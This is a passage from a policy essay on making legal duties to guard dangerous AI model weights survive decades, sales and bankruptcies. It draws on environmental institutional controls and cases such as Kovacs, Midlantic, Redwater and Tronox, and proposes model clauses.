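A single mistake was often enough to disable an individual control. The system as a whole was more robust, because it failed only when a physical barrier was breached, and a breach required an earlier failure in the institutional controls. The institutional failure didn't seem to be enough by itself to make the system fail, and it could go unnoticed until a later event exposed it. The events that started these sequences included poor information management, a lack of awareness among the people affected, and too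 little money.

The same order of failure is plausible for AI weights, although seven cases can't prove that it always holds, and the fault trees partly reflect how the analyst chose to draw them. Suppose the example developer loses its list of who holds the encryption keys. The loss causes no immediate harm, because the file is still encrypted and the door is still locked. The harm comes years later, when a contractor clears out the building. The physical barrier gives people time to discover the error, but it isn't an independent backup, because the same neglect that led to the lost list will eventually leave the lock unrepaired.

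### Using controls without relying on them

After reviewing cases like these in 2000, the National Research Council found no convincing evidence that institutional controls are reliable over the long term. Other things being equal, it preferred removing contamination to isolating it, and preferred either to relying on rules about how people behave. It thought the main question was often when a restriction would fail and what would happen then.

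The Council still supported using controls. Its 1995 committee on Yucca Mountain had concluded that they could not be relied on to keep people out of a repository, but that operators should use them anyway as an added layer of protection. The 2000 report treats this as consistent with its own position. Whoever is responsible for the hazard should first remove or isolate as much of it as is practical, and should not use a promise of future vigilance as a reason to do less.

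Federal rules for low-level radioactive waste set time limits based on the same idea. A government must own the disposal site and control access to it, but the design may not depend on that control for more than 100 years. The most hazardous waste allowed at these sites needs physical barriers that will work for 500 years. A 50-year AI duty would fit within the 100-year allowance, but that allowance is for sites under government control, and extending it to a company would be generous.

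Many controls have worked, which is a good reply to the Council's pessimism. In the Environmental Law Institute's press release about its four case studies, Pendergrass said that many of the controls had succeeded and others had failed, although the successful ones were too recent to judge over the long term. More recently, Hartwell's *Strengthening Superfund Cleanups With Land Use Institutional Controls* called land-use controls an "unsung hero" that can work where local governments are committed to them.

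Oversight also caught some failures before they did their full damage, as it did with the Oak Ridge well. On Bikini Atoll, medical checks showed that returning islanders were absorbing too much radiation from local food. The published cases are a biased sample. They underrepresent restrictions that work without incident for 40 years, because nobody has a reason to write about them, but they also omit violations that no one has discovered.

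Some controls have a better record because they need less attention. Federal rules forbid new hazardous waste facilities close to active earthquake faults, and nuclear plants have to meet their own siting standards. Pendergrass reported that, as of 1996, no earthquake had caused a release from either kind of facility. He attributed this partly to the fact that officials have to make only one correct decision, before construction, and don't have to stay vigilant afterward. Earthquakes are rare, so this is weak evidence of success, but the reasoning is sound. Deleting a dangerous model has the same advantage over guarding it for 50 years, if the developer can show that no copies remain.

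Adding more layers of protection also helps, but only up to a point. Gas companies protect buried pipes with warning signs, telephone hotlines, public advertising and local permit rules. Even so, accidents on American gas pipelines killed about seven people a year in the early 1990s. Pendergrass explains that so many people dig in so many places that some will get past every layer. This should be a bigger concern for monitoring duties than for containment duties, because a rule about training runs has to reach everyone who can afford the chips, while few people are near a single locked model.

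### Five kinds of failure

Most of the failures on contaminated land fall into five groups. The table gives an example of each and shows what the same failure might look like at the example developer.

| Kind of failure | On land | At the example developer |
|---|---|---|
| Never put in place | Site managers believed in controls that did not exist | The plan requires outside monitoring, but nobody signs the contract |
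| Not known to the user | Homebuyers at Love Canal had not heard of the deed notice | An engineer finds an unlabelled drive and copies it to a newer system |
| Not enforceable | The notice gave nobody the power to stop the school | A buyer takes over the servers without accepting the duty |
| Not checked | Groundwater pumping continued for at least a year | The company certifies its own security and no inspector visits |
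| Overridden for profit | Builders with a stake in rebuilding assessed flood damage | Managers decide that the model is safe enough to sell |

Lack of legal force is a fairly common problem. Seven of the 32 recent Superfund sites in GAO's study had controls that only provided information, though most of those seven also had other controls. Twelve of the 32 had court-approved settlements, which do not by themselves bind a later owner. In one state, officials can enforce a deed restriction for only 21 years after it is recorded. Under that limit, the example developer's duties would have no legal force for most of their term.

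Compulsory checks can also go undone for long periods. In March 1999, 143 of EPA's five-year reviews were overdue by an average of 17 months, and the backlog had tripled since 1995, according to the National Research Council.

The evidence is thinnest for controls that someone knowingly overrode for money, perhaps because people who do this rarely explain themselves. The Council expected trouble wherever a restriction prevents profitable use of desirable land. The clearest example in Pendergrass's survey comes from flood insurance. Under the rules, older buildings on American floodplains lost their eligibility for federal insurance if a flood damaged half or more of the structure. Local builders often estimated the damage, and they stood to gain from insured rebuilding. The government could suspend communities that failed to enforce the rules, but it had suspended only six for that reason,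 out of more than 18,400 in the programme.

These failures need different remedies. The easiest to prevent is probably the failure to put a control in place at all, because a regulator can refuse to issue the example developer's training licence until it has seen the signed monitoring contract. Better records would help the engineer with the unlabelled drive, but they wouldn't stop managers who want to sell the model, since those managers already know what the duty requires. Stopping them requires someone outside the company who has the power to block the sale and no share in the proceeds.

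## Writing a control that a later official can find and enforce

Whether an outsider can block a sale depends partly on how the control is worded. The people who negotiate a control know what they meant, but an official who opens the file in 2060 will have only the text. She must be able to work out from the text what the danger was, what the company must do about it and whether she can make the company comply.

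### Seven questions for the drafter

GAO found that most planning documents did not adequately cover the four points in EPA's guidance from 2000. EPA's *Institutional Controls* (2012), a longer guide, recommends that the documents also describe the risk behind the control, map the restricted area and state how long the control has to last. With enforcement and succession added, the drafter of an AI control has seven questions to answer, in this order:

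1. What harm should the control prevent?
2. What must somebody do, or not do?
3. When does the duty start, and when does it end?
4. Who performs it?
5. Who checks?
6. Who can go to court if the duty-holder breaks it?
7. What happens if any of these people or organisations disappears?

The control states the harm first because later officials will use it to interpret the rest. EPA gives the example of a capped landfill where a control bans heavy machinery but allows soccer fields. Someone who knows the aim is to protect the cap can judge a proposal the drafter never thought of, such as a car park.

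The second answer should describe conduct, because a label can permit what the control was meant to prevent. EPA warns that a zone marked "industrial" may still allow a child-care centre and, under some zoning rules, houses. A ban on "releasing" a model has the same weakness if the company can sell the weights privately to one customer and deny that this is a release.

A good end point is one an inspector can measure, as in EPA's example of a ban on drinking groundwater until the contamination falls to the legal limit. Some controls take a long time to arrange, so EPA suggests using an order to stop the present owner from disturbing a site while the local government works on a permanent restriction. The example developer should accept its containment duty before training ends, because staff could otherwise copy the finished weights before any rule forbids it.

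EPA advises anyone choosing a body to look after a control on land to ask whether that body is likely to exist for the whole period and whether it will spend money on upkeep and sue violators. Inside a company, the drafter should name a post rather than a person. EPA also recommends a yearly review, unless there is a reason to choose another interval, and more than one monitor, with one in the lead.

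An ordinary business contract can often leave the seventh question unanswered, because both sides expect to exist until the contract ends. The example developer can't assume that both sides will exist for 50 years.

### The four legal forms

The drafter must also choose a legal form, which determines whom the duty binds. One of EPA's four groups of land controls is private controls. These are mainly easements, which give someone a right over another person's land, and covenants, which are promises about how an owner will use their land. In both cases the owner grants the right to a second party, the grantee, who can enforce it.

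| Legal form | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | How it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private covenants and easements | The owner who signs and, if state law allows, later owners | The grantee, and any outsider to whom the document gives that right | A court refuses to apply it to a new owner, or a lender with an older mortgage forecloses |
| Government rules, such as zoning | Everyone in the area | The state or local government responsible for the rule | The government repeals it, grants an exception or lets it expire |
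| Notices, such as deed notices and registers of contaminated sites | Usually nobody | Usually nobody | The owner removes the notice, or the records office deletes it after a set period |
| Orders and permits | The parties that the document names | The agency that issued it | The land passes to someone else, the permit expires or the agency closes the case |

Government rules reach the most people, but EPA can't make a local government adopt one or keep it. A council may also accidentally remove the protection when it rezones an area for an unrelated reason. Excelsior Springs, Missouri, reduced this risk by signing an agreement with the state's natural resources department. The city promised to tell the state about any change to its ordinance restricting groundwater use, and to contact the state before drilling a drinking-water well in the area.

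Orders and permits work well against a known company because the agency can enforce them directly. But federal permits for hazardous waste facilities last ten years, so a 50-year duty on the same terms would need four renewals. Orders don't expire, but EPA warns that companies are often anxious to close them once construction is over, even where the restrictions have to continue.

Because the forms lapse in different ways, EPA recommends combining them. An order can bind the current owner, while a covenant binds the next one and a notice warns anyone who checks the records. The National Research Council calls this layering and distinguishes it from redundancy, in which several organisations have the same task. It recommends both, but says redundancy needs careful coordination and mutual trust "to avoid chaos".

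Most of these forms apply easily to AI. A licence to train is a permit, a statute that bans certain releases is a government rule, and a warning published with a model is a notice. AI has no close equivalent of the covenant, which is designed to bind each successive owner of a property.

### How a model law repaired the covenant

Even on land, covenants have often failed to bind later owners. A contract normally binds only the people who make it. Judges made exceptions for promises about land but kept them narrow, which gave later owners several ways to escape a cleanup covenant. In some states, only a neighbouring landowner could enforce an easement, and environmental agencies rarely own the neighbouring land. Some courts also refused to recognise new kinds of restriction. They were especially suspicious of duties to do something, such as testing the water, and lawyers called an easement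 that imposed such a duty on the landowner "spurious". A covenant could also end when a county sold the land for unpaid taxes, or when nobody had enforced it for years.

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Environmental Covenants Act* (2003) is a model law that removes most of these ways to escape a covenant. It applies only in states that have adopted it, about two dozen so far. Under the Act, a covenant created as part of an official cleanup runs with the land, meaning it binds each later owner. It is valid even if the holder (the Act's term for the grantee) owns no land nearby. It can require work as well as forbid it, and it stays in force if the holder dies or ceases to exist.

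The Act also gives the right to enforce a covenant to everyone who signed it, the state environmental regulator, the local government, anyone else the covenant names, and anyone whose property or legal liability a violation may affect. It lets them ask a court to order compliance but not to award damages, and it gives the general public no right to sue. At Love Canal, a covenant like this would have allowed the city or the state to go to court to stop the school, but one of them would still have had to decide to do so.

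A covenant under the Act is perpetual unless its own terms limit its duration or someone ends it through one of a few formal procedures. Neither a tax sale nor a long period without enforcement can extinguish it. Surviving a lapse in enforcement would be valuable for AI controls, since people are most likely to stop enforcing a rule after many years without a problem.

To help later officials, the covenant must describe the land and the restrictions, name every holder and give the location of any official file on the cleanup. Once it is in the land records of every county where the land lies, the law treats buyers as knowing about it, even if they have not looked. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws concedes that this legal fiction is "no substitute for real information", and suggests maps in record offices, signs on the site and public databases.

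The Act leaves two gaps that matter to a drafter. First, if a lender forecloses on a mortgage older than the covenant, the covenant ends unless the lender has agreed to rank behind it. In the commentary's example of a $5 million mortgage, an agency could properly refuse to sign the covenant until the lender agreed. Second, an agency takes on no duties merely by signing, so a regulator can sign a covenant without having to inspect anything. A drafter can close this gap by including the inspections as an express promise by the agency, which does bind it.

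### What could play the part of the land title for AI

A buyer who ignores the land records may lose money, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights can use the model without proving ownership. Licence conditions, a public register and duties on hardware could each serve some of the functions of a land title, but they fail in different ways when a copy leaks.

Licence conditions would be the easiest to introduce. The developer would give the weights only to people who accepted the containment duty and promised to impose it on the next recipient. EPA describes orders and permits that work this way at hazardous waste sites, where the owner may not sell unless the buyer accepts the restrictions and agrees to bind later buyers. This works as long as every recipient keeps the promise, but a thief, or a company that unknowingly buys the stolen copy, will not have made it.

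A public register of restricted models could help extend the restrictions to buyers who did not know about them. For each model, it would name the duty-holder, the restrictions and the people who can enforce them. A legislature could then require anyone who holds a listed model to obey its restrictions, even if they never signed an agreement. This would be the closest equivalent to a duty that runs with the land, which binds each new owner.

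The register would need a way to recognise a model. It could store a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, but changing even one weight almost certainly changes the hash, so a compressed or further-trained copy would no longer match. The entry should therefore also include a description of the model and the location of a secure reference copy or test results that inspectors can use for comparison. Storage locations should stay confidential, because a public list would help thieves.

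The register would also have to track the weights and the business that made them. The commentary on the 2003 Act gives the example of a fictional company, Peter Plating, that pollutes a site in Hartford, Connecticut. Decades later, the land belongs to a dissolved company whose owner has moved away, while the plating business belongs to a British corporation. An AI developer could split in the same way if one buyer took its research staff and another took its servers.

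After a theft, the register would still show every authorised copy in its proper place, which could be falsely reassuring. Duty-holders would therefore have to be required to report suspected losses. People would also have to consult the register, and EPA notes that developers and local officials don't always check state registers of contaminated sites. Money is a smaller problem, because fees could pay for the register, as they do for many company and land registries.

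Tying duties to data centres or chips would have an advantage, because physical equipment can't be copied the way software can. The law could require operators to check the register before they run a large model. American excavation crews similarly call a "one-call" service before digging to learn where pipes and cables lie, and EPA suggests using these services to flag contaminated ground as well. Such a check happens just before the dangerous act, whereas a title search happens only when somebody sells property or borrows against it.

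This method suits monitoring and licensing better than containment, because a stolen copy can run on far fewer chips than were needed to train the model. A copy that reaches a foreign operator or a small private cluster would escape the check. Operators would also have to look inside customers' files, which many customers encrypt to prevent that. Chips wear out well before 50 years, so the duty should fall on whoever operates the site.

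A register with legal force looks like the best foundation, and checks at data centres would give people a reason to consult it. Neither would do much against a thief in a country that ignores the register. Containment still depends mainly on physical security and encryption, and the purpose of the legal record is to make sure that somebody keeps maintaining them.

### A vague promise rewritten

Suppose the example developer has published this promise: "We will keep the model secure and will not release it until it is safe." The promise doesn't specify a harm or a test of safety, and the developer may no longer exist by 2060 to keep it. A containment clause that answers all seven questions might read as follows.

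> 1. This duty exists to stop attackers from using Model M to break into the control systems of power and water plants. The Regulator's file 26-014 contains the test results that show the danger.
> 2. The Company must keep every copy of Model M's weights, including any compressed, altered or further-trained version, encrypted to the Regulator's current standard and stored on machines listed in the register. It must not run, copy, move, sell or share the weights without the Regulator's written consent.
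> 3. The duty starts on 1 January 2027. It ends on 31 December 2076, or earlier if the Regulator confirms in writing that the Company has destroyed every copy. Failure to enforce the duty does not end it.
> 4. The Company's chief security officer must carry out the duty, but the Company remains responsible for it. The officer must attach a notice of this duty to every listed machine and give a copy to any buyer before a sale.
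> 5. An inspector whom the Regulator appoints and the Company pays must visit every listed machine at least once a year, count the copies and report to the Regulator and the state attorney general. The Company must report any suspected loss to both within 24 hours.
> 6. The Regulator, the attorney general and the Successor named in the register may each ask a court to order compliance, without first proving that anyone has suffered harm.
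> 7. If the Company ceases to exist or loses control of a listed machine, the Successor takes over the duty at once. If the inspector, the Successor or another enforcer ceases to exist, the remaining enforcers must name a replacement with the same powers within 60 days. If they do not, a court may. The duty continues in the meantime.

Much of this wording is there to block a particular excuse or accident.

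| Phrase | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| "to break into the control systems of power and water plants" | A new manager drops the rule because nobody remembers its purpose |
| "any compressed, altered or further-trained version" | The company argues that a modified copy is a different model |
| "run, copy, move, sell or share" | The company sells the weights privately and says this is not a release |
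| "Failure to enforce the duty does not end it" | A buyer claims that the duty lapsed after ten quiet years |
| "chief security officer" | The duty leaves with the engineer who understood it |
| "attach a notice" | Somebody finds an unlabelled drive and copies it |
| "count the copies" | The inspector tests the locks but never asks how many copies exist |
| "may each ask a court" | The only enforcer loses interest or runs out of money |
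| "without first proving that anyone has suffered harm" | The court waits for a leak that nobody can reverse |
| "takes over the duty at once" | The machines sit unguarded while lawyers look for a successor |

The company can't achieve all of this by contract. Its signature doesn't bind a future buyer or oblige the Successor to take over, and a court may find that an outsider has no right to sue. The clause should therefore be a condition of the company's training licence, under a statute that gives it the kind of force the 2003 Act gives a covenant. Even then, insolvency law may override parts of it.

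Detailed wording can also become outdated. Clause 2 requires encryption but names no method, because a method that is secure in 2026 may be easy to break long before 2076. The regulator can update its technical standard without renegotiating the duty.

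## Binding the next owner after a merger, sale or bankruptcy

Clause 7 of the rewritten promise passes the containment duty to a named Successor if the company ceases to exist. Mergers and acquisitions are the most common way for listed firms to disappear, but in some acquisitions the old company survives as a legal shell after its staff, computers and models go to the buyer. Whether a safety duty goes with the models depends on the legal form of the deal, which the parties usually choose to reduce tax or avoid liabilities.

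### What each kind of deal does to a duty

| Deal | Who owes the duty afterwards | How the duty can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Merger | The surviving company | Its managers don't know about the duty |
| Share purchase | The same company, under a new owner | The owner takes out the money needed to perform it |
| Asset sale | The seller, unless an exception applies | The seller no longer has the weights |
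| Spin-off | Whichever company the parent chooses | The parent chooses the weaker one |
| Liquidation | Nobody, once the company dissolves | The trustee sells or abandons the weights |

A merger is legally the safest of these, because the surviving company automatically takes over the old one's debts and duties. After a share purchase, the developer still owes the duty because it is the same legal person, but its new owner usually doesn't. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court confirmed that a parent company isn't liable for a subsidiary's pollution just because it owns and controls the subsidiary. A parent can therefore take much of a subsidiary's cash as dividends, leaving the subsidiary barely able to afford its duty.

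### When a buyer of assets inherits the duty

Successor liability is the set of rules that decide when a buyer inherits the old company's duties. In American states, a company that buys another's assets normally doesn't take on its liabilities. Without that rule, few people would risk buying a used factory from a firm with unknown debts. Courts make four main exceptions:

- The buyer agreed to take on the liability, in words or by its conduct.
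- The deal was a merger in all but name, typically because the seller closed down and its shareholders received shares in the buyer.
- The buyer is the old business under a new name, with the same owners.
- The parties arranged the sale to escape the liability.

Some states add another exception for defective products when the buyer continues the same product line. A federal court in New York applied these rules in *Allied Princess Bay Co. #2 v. Atochem N. Am., Inc* (1993), holding the corporate successor of a contaminated site's former owner liable to the current owner for cleanup costs.

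The exceptions are less useful for guarding weights, because courts apply them after a dispute has begun and mostly to decide who pays. None of the four clearly applies to an ordinary sale, such as one in which an unrelated rival pays cash for the example developer's model and declines to take on the containment duty.

AI companies also make deals that are neither mergers nor sales. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including two of its founders, and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection carried on under new managers. If Inflection had owed a containment duty, the duty would have stayed with the company, but many of the people who knew how to carry it out would have been working for Microsoft.

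A statute can avoid these difficulties by attaching liability to the property. In *State of New York v. Shore Realty Corp* (1985), a federal appeals court ruled that a company that had bought a contaminated site was liable under the Superfund law for the state's response costs, even though others had dumped the waste. Congress later gave a defence to buyers who had investigated a site carefully and had no reason to know of the contamination, which encourages buyers to investigate before they buy.

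### Kerr-McGee and Tronox

Kerr-McGee, an Oklahoma energy company, built up environmental liabilities over several decades, including abandoned uranium mines on Navajo land, wood-treatment plants contaminated with creosote, and a Nevada site that leaked perchlorate, a rocket-fuel ingredient. By the early 2000s, the company's value came mainly from oil and gas, and the old liabilities made the company less attractive to a buyer.

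In 2002 Kerr-McGee moved its oil and gas business into a new company and left the old liabilities with its white pigment business, later named Tronox. Kerr-McGee sold some of Tronox's shares to the public in November 2005 and distributed the rest to its own shareholders in March 2006. Less than three months later, Anadarko Petroleum agreed to buy Kerr-McGee for about $18 billion, including debt. Tronox filed for bankruptcy in January 2009.

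A trust acting for Tronox's creditors sued Kerr-McGee and Anadarko, and the US government joined the case. They relied on fraudulent-transfer law, which lets a court undo a transfer if the debtor made it to keep property from its creditors, or if the debtor received too little in return and was left unable to pay its debts. In December 2013 Judge Allan Gropper of the federal bankruptcy court in Manhattan ruled against Kerr-McGee on both grounds. He estimated damages of between $5.15 billion and $14.17 billion.

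In April 2014, the Justice Department announced a $5.15 billion settlement, including about $4.4 billion for environmental cleanup and claims. The department called it the largest recovery for environmental cleanup it had ever obtained. About $1 billion was for about 50 of the Navajo uranium mines.

The case shows that a parent company can't always escape a duty by transferring it to a weak company, but the money didn't arrive until January 2015, six years after the bankruptcy. Someone could copy unguarded model weights long before a payment like that arrived.

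Time limits are another weakness. Fraudulent-transfer claims usually reach back two to six years before the bankruptcy, and the 2002 reorganisation happened slightly earlier. Judge Gropper still counted it because he treated the reorganisation and the spin-off as a single scheme. If an AI developer spun off its containment duty into a company with enough money to last ten years, a claim would probably come too late.

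### Whether safety comes before creditors

When a company goes into liquidation, a court-supervised trustee sells its property and pays its creditors in an order set by law. Lenders with security over particular property are usually paid first from its sale. If a safety duty counts as a claim, meaning a right to payment, the regulator has to share what is left with other creditors. Otherwise, the trustee may have to perform the duty before paying anyone.

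#### Ohio v. Kovacs

William Kovacs was chief executive of Chem-Dyne, which ran a hazardous waste site in Hamilton, Ohio. In 1979 he signed a settlement under which a court ordered him and the company to stop polluting and bringing in waste, remove specified waste already there, and pay $75,000 for harm to wildlife. They didn't comply, so the state had a court appoint a receiver, an official who took control of the site and their other assets to do the cleanup. Kovacs then went bankrupt, and Ohio tried to claim part of his later income.

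In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that bankruptcy had wiped out Kovacs's obligation under a cleanup order. Once a receiver had taken over the site, Kovacs couldn't clean it up himself and the state wanted only money from him, so the order had become a debt.

The ruling left Ohio with other powers. The justices did not hold that bankruptcy cancelled the order against bringing in more waste, and they wrote that anyone in possession of the site, including someone who bought it from a trustee, must obey the state's environmental laws. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor added that a state could protect itself by giving cleanup judgments the status of a lien, a legal charge on the debtor's property. She also observed that a claim can help a regulator when the debtor is a company, because a liquidated company usually dissolves and a share of its remaining property may be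 all the regulator can get.

Some later courts read *Kovacs* narrowly. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* concerned an order requiring Apex Oil to clean up a site that posed an imminent danger. Apex had already been through bankruptcy and no longer ran a refinery, so it would have to hire another company to do the work, at a cost of roughly $150 million. A federal appeals court nevertheless held in 2009 that the order was not a claim, because the statute didn't let the government demand money instead of a cleanup. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. An AI statute should likewise give the regulator a right to have the weights guarded or destroyed, without letting the company pay instead.

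#### Midlantic

Quanta Resources, which processed waste oil in New York and New Jersey, went bankrupt while holding about 470,000 gallons of contaminated oil. The trustee couldn't sell the New York site because disposal would cost more than the property was worth. Bankruptcy law lets a trustee abandon burdensome property, so he abandoned the site. He removed the 24-hour guards and shut down the fire-suppression system, and New York then spent about $2.5 million on decontamination.

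In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the US Supreme Court held 5–4 that a bankruptcy trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law "reasonably designed to protect the public health or safety from identified hazards." The dissenters argued that notifying the authorities would almost always be enough. In their view, New York and New Jersey also wanted to get ahead of other creditors. They accepted that there might be an exception for a real emergency that only the trustee could prevent, such as dynamite on a furnace in a school basement.

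Midlantic would help a regulator if a trustee dismissed the guards at a data centre that held dangerous weights, but only if a safety law already required those guards. The majority also described its exception as narrow, covering imminent and identifiable harm but not speculative future violations. A creditor could argue that the theft of a model is speculative. The regulator would have a better answer if the duty specified the harm and cited test results, as clause 1 does for attacks on power and water plants. The decision didn't settle whether New York could recover its costs ahead of other creditors.

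#### Redwater

Canada went further. Redwater, an Alberta oil and gas company, went bankrupt in 2015 with more than a hundred wells, pipelines and facilities. Most of the wells were dry. Its receiver, who later became the trustee, took control of the 17 most productive wells, planning to sell them to pay creditors, and disowned the rest. Alberta's regulator ordered the company to dismantle the disowned sites, and could also block the transfer of the licences a buyer would need.

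In *Orphan Well Association v. Grant Thornton Ltd* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled by five votes to two that the money from the sales had to pay for cleaning up the sites before any creditor received anything. The trustee did not have to pay with its own money. The majority reasoned that the regulator was not a creditor, because the company owed its cleanup duties to its fellow citizens and the regulator would make no money from enforcing them (judgment reprinted in Alvarez & Marsal's *Book of Authorities of the Applicant*, 2021). The law firm BLG (2019) reported that the regulator's power to refuse licence transfers until the company had met its obligations did not make it a creditor either.

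Justice Suzanne Côté, dissenting, thought that the licensing scheme had in effect become a way to collect debts from a bankrupt company. Her objection has some force, because the lenders bore a cost that federal bankruptcy law might otherwise have spread differently. But if the lenders had won, the public or the rest of the industry would have paid for the cleanup, and the lenders were better placed than either to check the wells before lending.

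In both *Kovacs* and *Redwater*, it mattered whether the authorities had taken over the cleanup. In *Kovacs*, Ohio's receiver had taken the site, which helped turn the cleanup duty into a debt. In *Redwater*, the Canadian majority noted that Alberta's regulator had done no cleanup itself. A regulator that quickly seizes a failing company's model weights may make the public safer but weaken its own claim to be paid.

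### Model weights in a bankrupt estate

The trustees in *Midlantic* and *Redwater* wanted to get rid of property that nobody would buy. An AI company's trustee will probably want to sell the model weights, which could be the company's most valuable asset. According to the law firm Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, any legal protection for weights comes mostly from trade secret law. That protection depends on reasonable efforts to keep the weights secret, so creditors have some interest in security before the sale. However, the firm warns that companies in trouble have often cut security staff and spending.

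Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) explains that, under American law, a company in bankruptcy can often sell assets "free and clear" of other people's claims on them. It can also reject burdensome contracts, and the firm mentions AI licences that combine intellectual property with obligations about how to govern a model. Rejection counts as a breach, which generally leaves the other side with a claim for damages. A company could therefore escape a containment promise that exists only in a contract by making a small payment to the other party.

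Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* argues that a bankruptcy sale order can protect a buyer from liability for what the bankrupt company did, but not necessarily from liability for the buyer's own use of the model. The firm was discussing copyright, where it considers the question unsettled. If the same reasoning applies to safety law, a statute that regulates everyone who holds a dangerous model should bind the buyer from the day it acquires the model.

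Some of the advice in this literature works against containment. Baker Donelson recommends that customers negotiate escrow for model weights, in which a third party holds a copy and releases it to the customer if the developer becomes insolvent. That protects a business that depends on the model. But for a model judged too dangerous to release, escrow would create another copy just as the developer lost the ability to guard the model.

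Hardly any cases test these arguments. The best-known AI insolvency is that of Builder.ai, which said its AI could build apps and whose American business entered bankruptcy in Delaware in June 2025. The case mostly concerned alleged fraud and exaggerated claims about AI, including a question over whether human programmers had done the work, and it settled little about who can buy a model. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* (Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on companies that adapt or rent somebody else's model. It deliberately leaves out companies that both develop and provide their own, which are the most likely to hold dangerous weights.

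### What happened to 23andMe's promises

The genetic-testing company 23andMe is a better test of whether promises survive a change of owner. It went bankrupt in March 2025 and put its customer records up for sale, including DNA data from millions of people. The Federal Trade Commission and a number of states intervened. That June, the court approved a sale to a nonprofit led by Anne Wojcicki, a co-founder of the company. The buyer agreed to follow the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data.

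23andMe's privacy promises largely survived on paper, partly because of legal protections. The US Bankruptcy Code restricts sales of personal information that would break the company's own privacy policy. A court can approve such a sale only after an independent privacy ombudsman is appointed, and only if no one has shown that the sale would violate other law. The ombudsman advises the court but can't veto the sale. According to Baker Donelson, the 23andMe court also held that state privacy laws continued to apply to the sale.

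The court counted only the formal privacy policy in force on the day of the bankruptcy filing as the company's promise, and disregarded other statements on its website. A court might likewise disregard an AI developer's blog posts and interviews about safety. The section also covers only personal information, so a judge would have no similar instruction to consider a promise about model weights. Finally, a locked model would have no customers to defend it, whereas 23andMe had millions who could complain or delete their data.

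### Whether any law makes safety duties follow the weights

No AI law now in force appears to require whoever holds a dangerous model to contain it. The AI laws that Chafetz and colleagues cite deal with transparency and consumer protection and do not address bankruptcy. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A company that only bought the weights would seem to fall outside that definition. The security commitment in the EU's Code of Practice binds only companies that sign the code.

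New York came closer with the RAISE Act. Under the version the state legislature passed in June 2025, a person who received full intellectual property rights in a frontier model would become its "large developer" and owe the same duties. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to rewrite much of it, so the passage is more useful as a model for drafters than as proof of current law. The original wording applied only when the seller kept no rights, so it would not have covered a customer with a licensed copy or someone who stole the model.

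### The example developer is sold, then liquidated

Suppose the example developer's containment and monitoring duties are conditions of its own licence, and a general statute requires anyone planning a large training run to get a licence. In year ten, the developer sells its weights, chips and research business to a rival for cash. The rival doesn't agree to take on any duties, and no exception to the ordinary rule applies. The table compares this sale with a liquidation in which the trustee sells the weights to the same rival.

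| Duty | After the asset sale | After the liquidation |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | The seller owes it but has no weights to guard, and the buyer has the weights but owes nothing | It ends when the company dissolves, and the buyer owes nothing |
| Monitoring | The seller has no training to report, and nobody inspects the buyer | Inspections stop when the money runs out |
| Licensing | The buyer needs its own licence before a large run | The buyer needs its own licence before a large run |

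Only the licensing duty still works after either deal, because the statute applies to training, and the buyer would have to do any further training itself. The statute doesn't stop the buyer from running or copying the existing model, since neither requires more training.

The order in which claims are paid in a liquidation also affects how long monitoring can continue. Forty years of outside monitoring remain at $20 million a year, or $800 million before counting any return on money set aside. Suppose the company's property sells for $500 million, a bank has a $400 million loan secured on all of it, and other creditors are owed $200 million. After the bank is paid, $100 million remains for unsecured claims of $1 billion. If the full cost of monitoring counts as one of those claims, the regulator receives $80 million, enough for four years. If safety obligations came first, as they did in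 *Redwater*, the $500 million would fund 25 years of monitoring and the bank would get nothing.

However, much of the $500 million might be the price of the weights, and a buyer would pay far less for a model it had to keep locked away. A stronger containment duty therefore leaves less money to pay for containment. It may also make the weights a burden that the trustee wants to abandon, which is the problem in *Midlantic*. Unlike with waste oil, though, the trustee can destroy the weights cheaply.

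### Terms that would close the gaps

The rewritten clause could include five more terms:

> 8. Nobody may transfer the weights or acquire control of the Company without the Regulator's written consent. The Regulator must refuse unless the new holder or owner has accepted this duty and shown that it can pay for it.
> 9. Anyone who holds the weights owes this duty, whether or not they have accepted it. A sale in bankruptcy does not remove it.
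> 10. If the Company assigns this duty to another company, both owe it until the Regulator releases one of them in writing.
> 11. The Company or its trustee must use the Company's property to pay for guarding, inspecting or destroying the weights before paying any other debt.
> 12. From the day the duty starts, the Custodian named in the register holds one of the two keys needed to decrypt the weights. If the Company misses an inspection or a payment, the Regulator may order it to deliver every copy to the Custodian. If no Custodian with enough money will take them, the Company or its trustee must destroy them in front of an inspector.

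The consent term follows the licence-transfer rule in *Redwater*, but it also covers purchases of the company's shares, which leave the weights with the same company. It lets the regulator act before the deal closes, while the parties still need its consent. Clause 9 covers unreported transfers. Clause 10 responds to Tronox by keeping a parent bound by a duty it moves into a weak company, so the parent gains little from the move.

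A developer can't create the priority in clause 11 by contract, because its other creditors haven't agreed to it. In the United States, Congress could change the order of payment, or a state could try the kind of lien that O'Connor described. Lenders would probably charge AI developers more or lend them less, but the priority would also give lenders a reason to ask about the weights before lending.

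The Custodian could be the same body as the Successor in clause 7. It should hold its key from the start, because American courts often refuse to enforce terms that take property from a company for going bankrupt. For the same reason, the trigger in clause 12 is a missed inspection or payment rather than bankruptcy itself. The order also has to come from the regulator, because a bankruptcy filing automatically stops private parties from seizing the company's property, but governments can generally continue to enforce safety laws. If the Successor tried to collect the machines by itself under clause 7, it would run into the ban on private seizures.

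Once the Custodian has the weights, the company can contribute only money, the same reason Ohio's cleanup order became a debt. The Custodian's funding would then depend on the priority in clause 11. If the company has nothing left by then, the money has to come from a bond or trust fund it set up earlier.

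## Protecting a company's own safety commitments when its ownership changes

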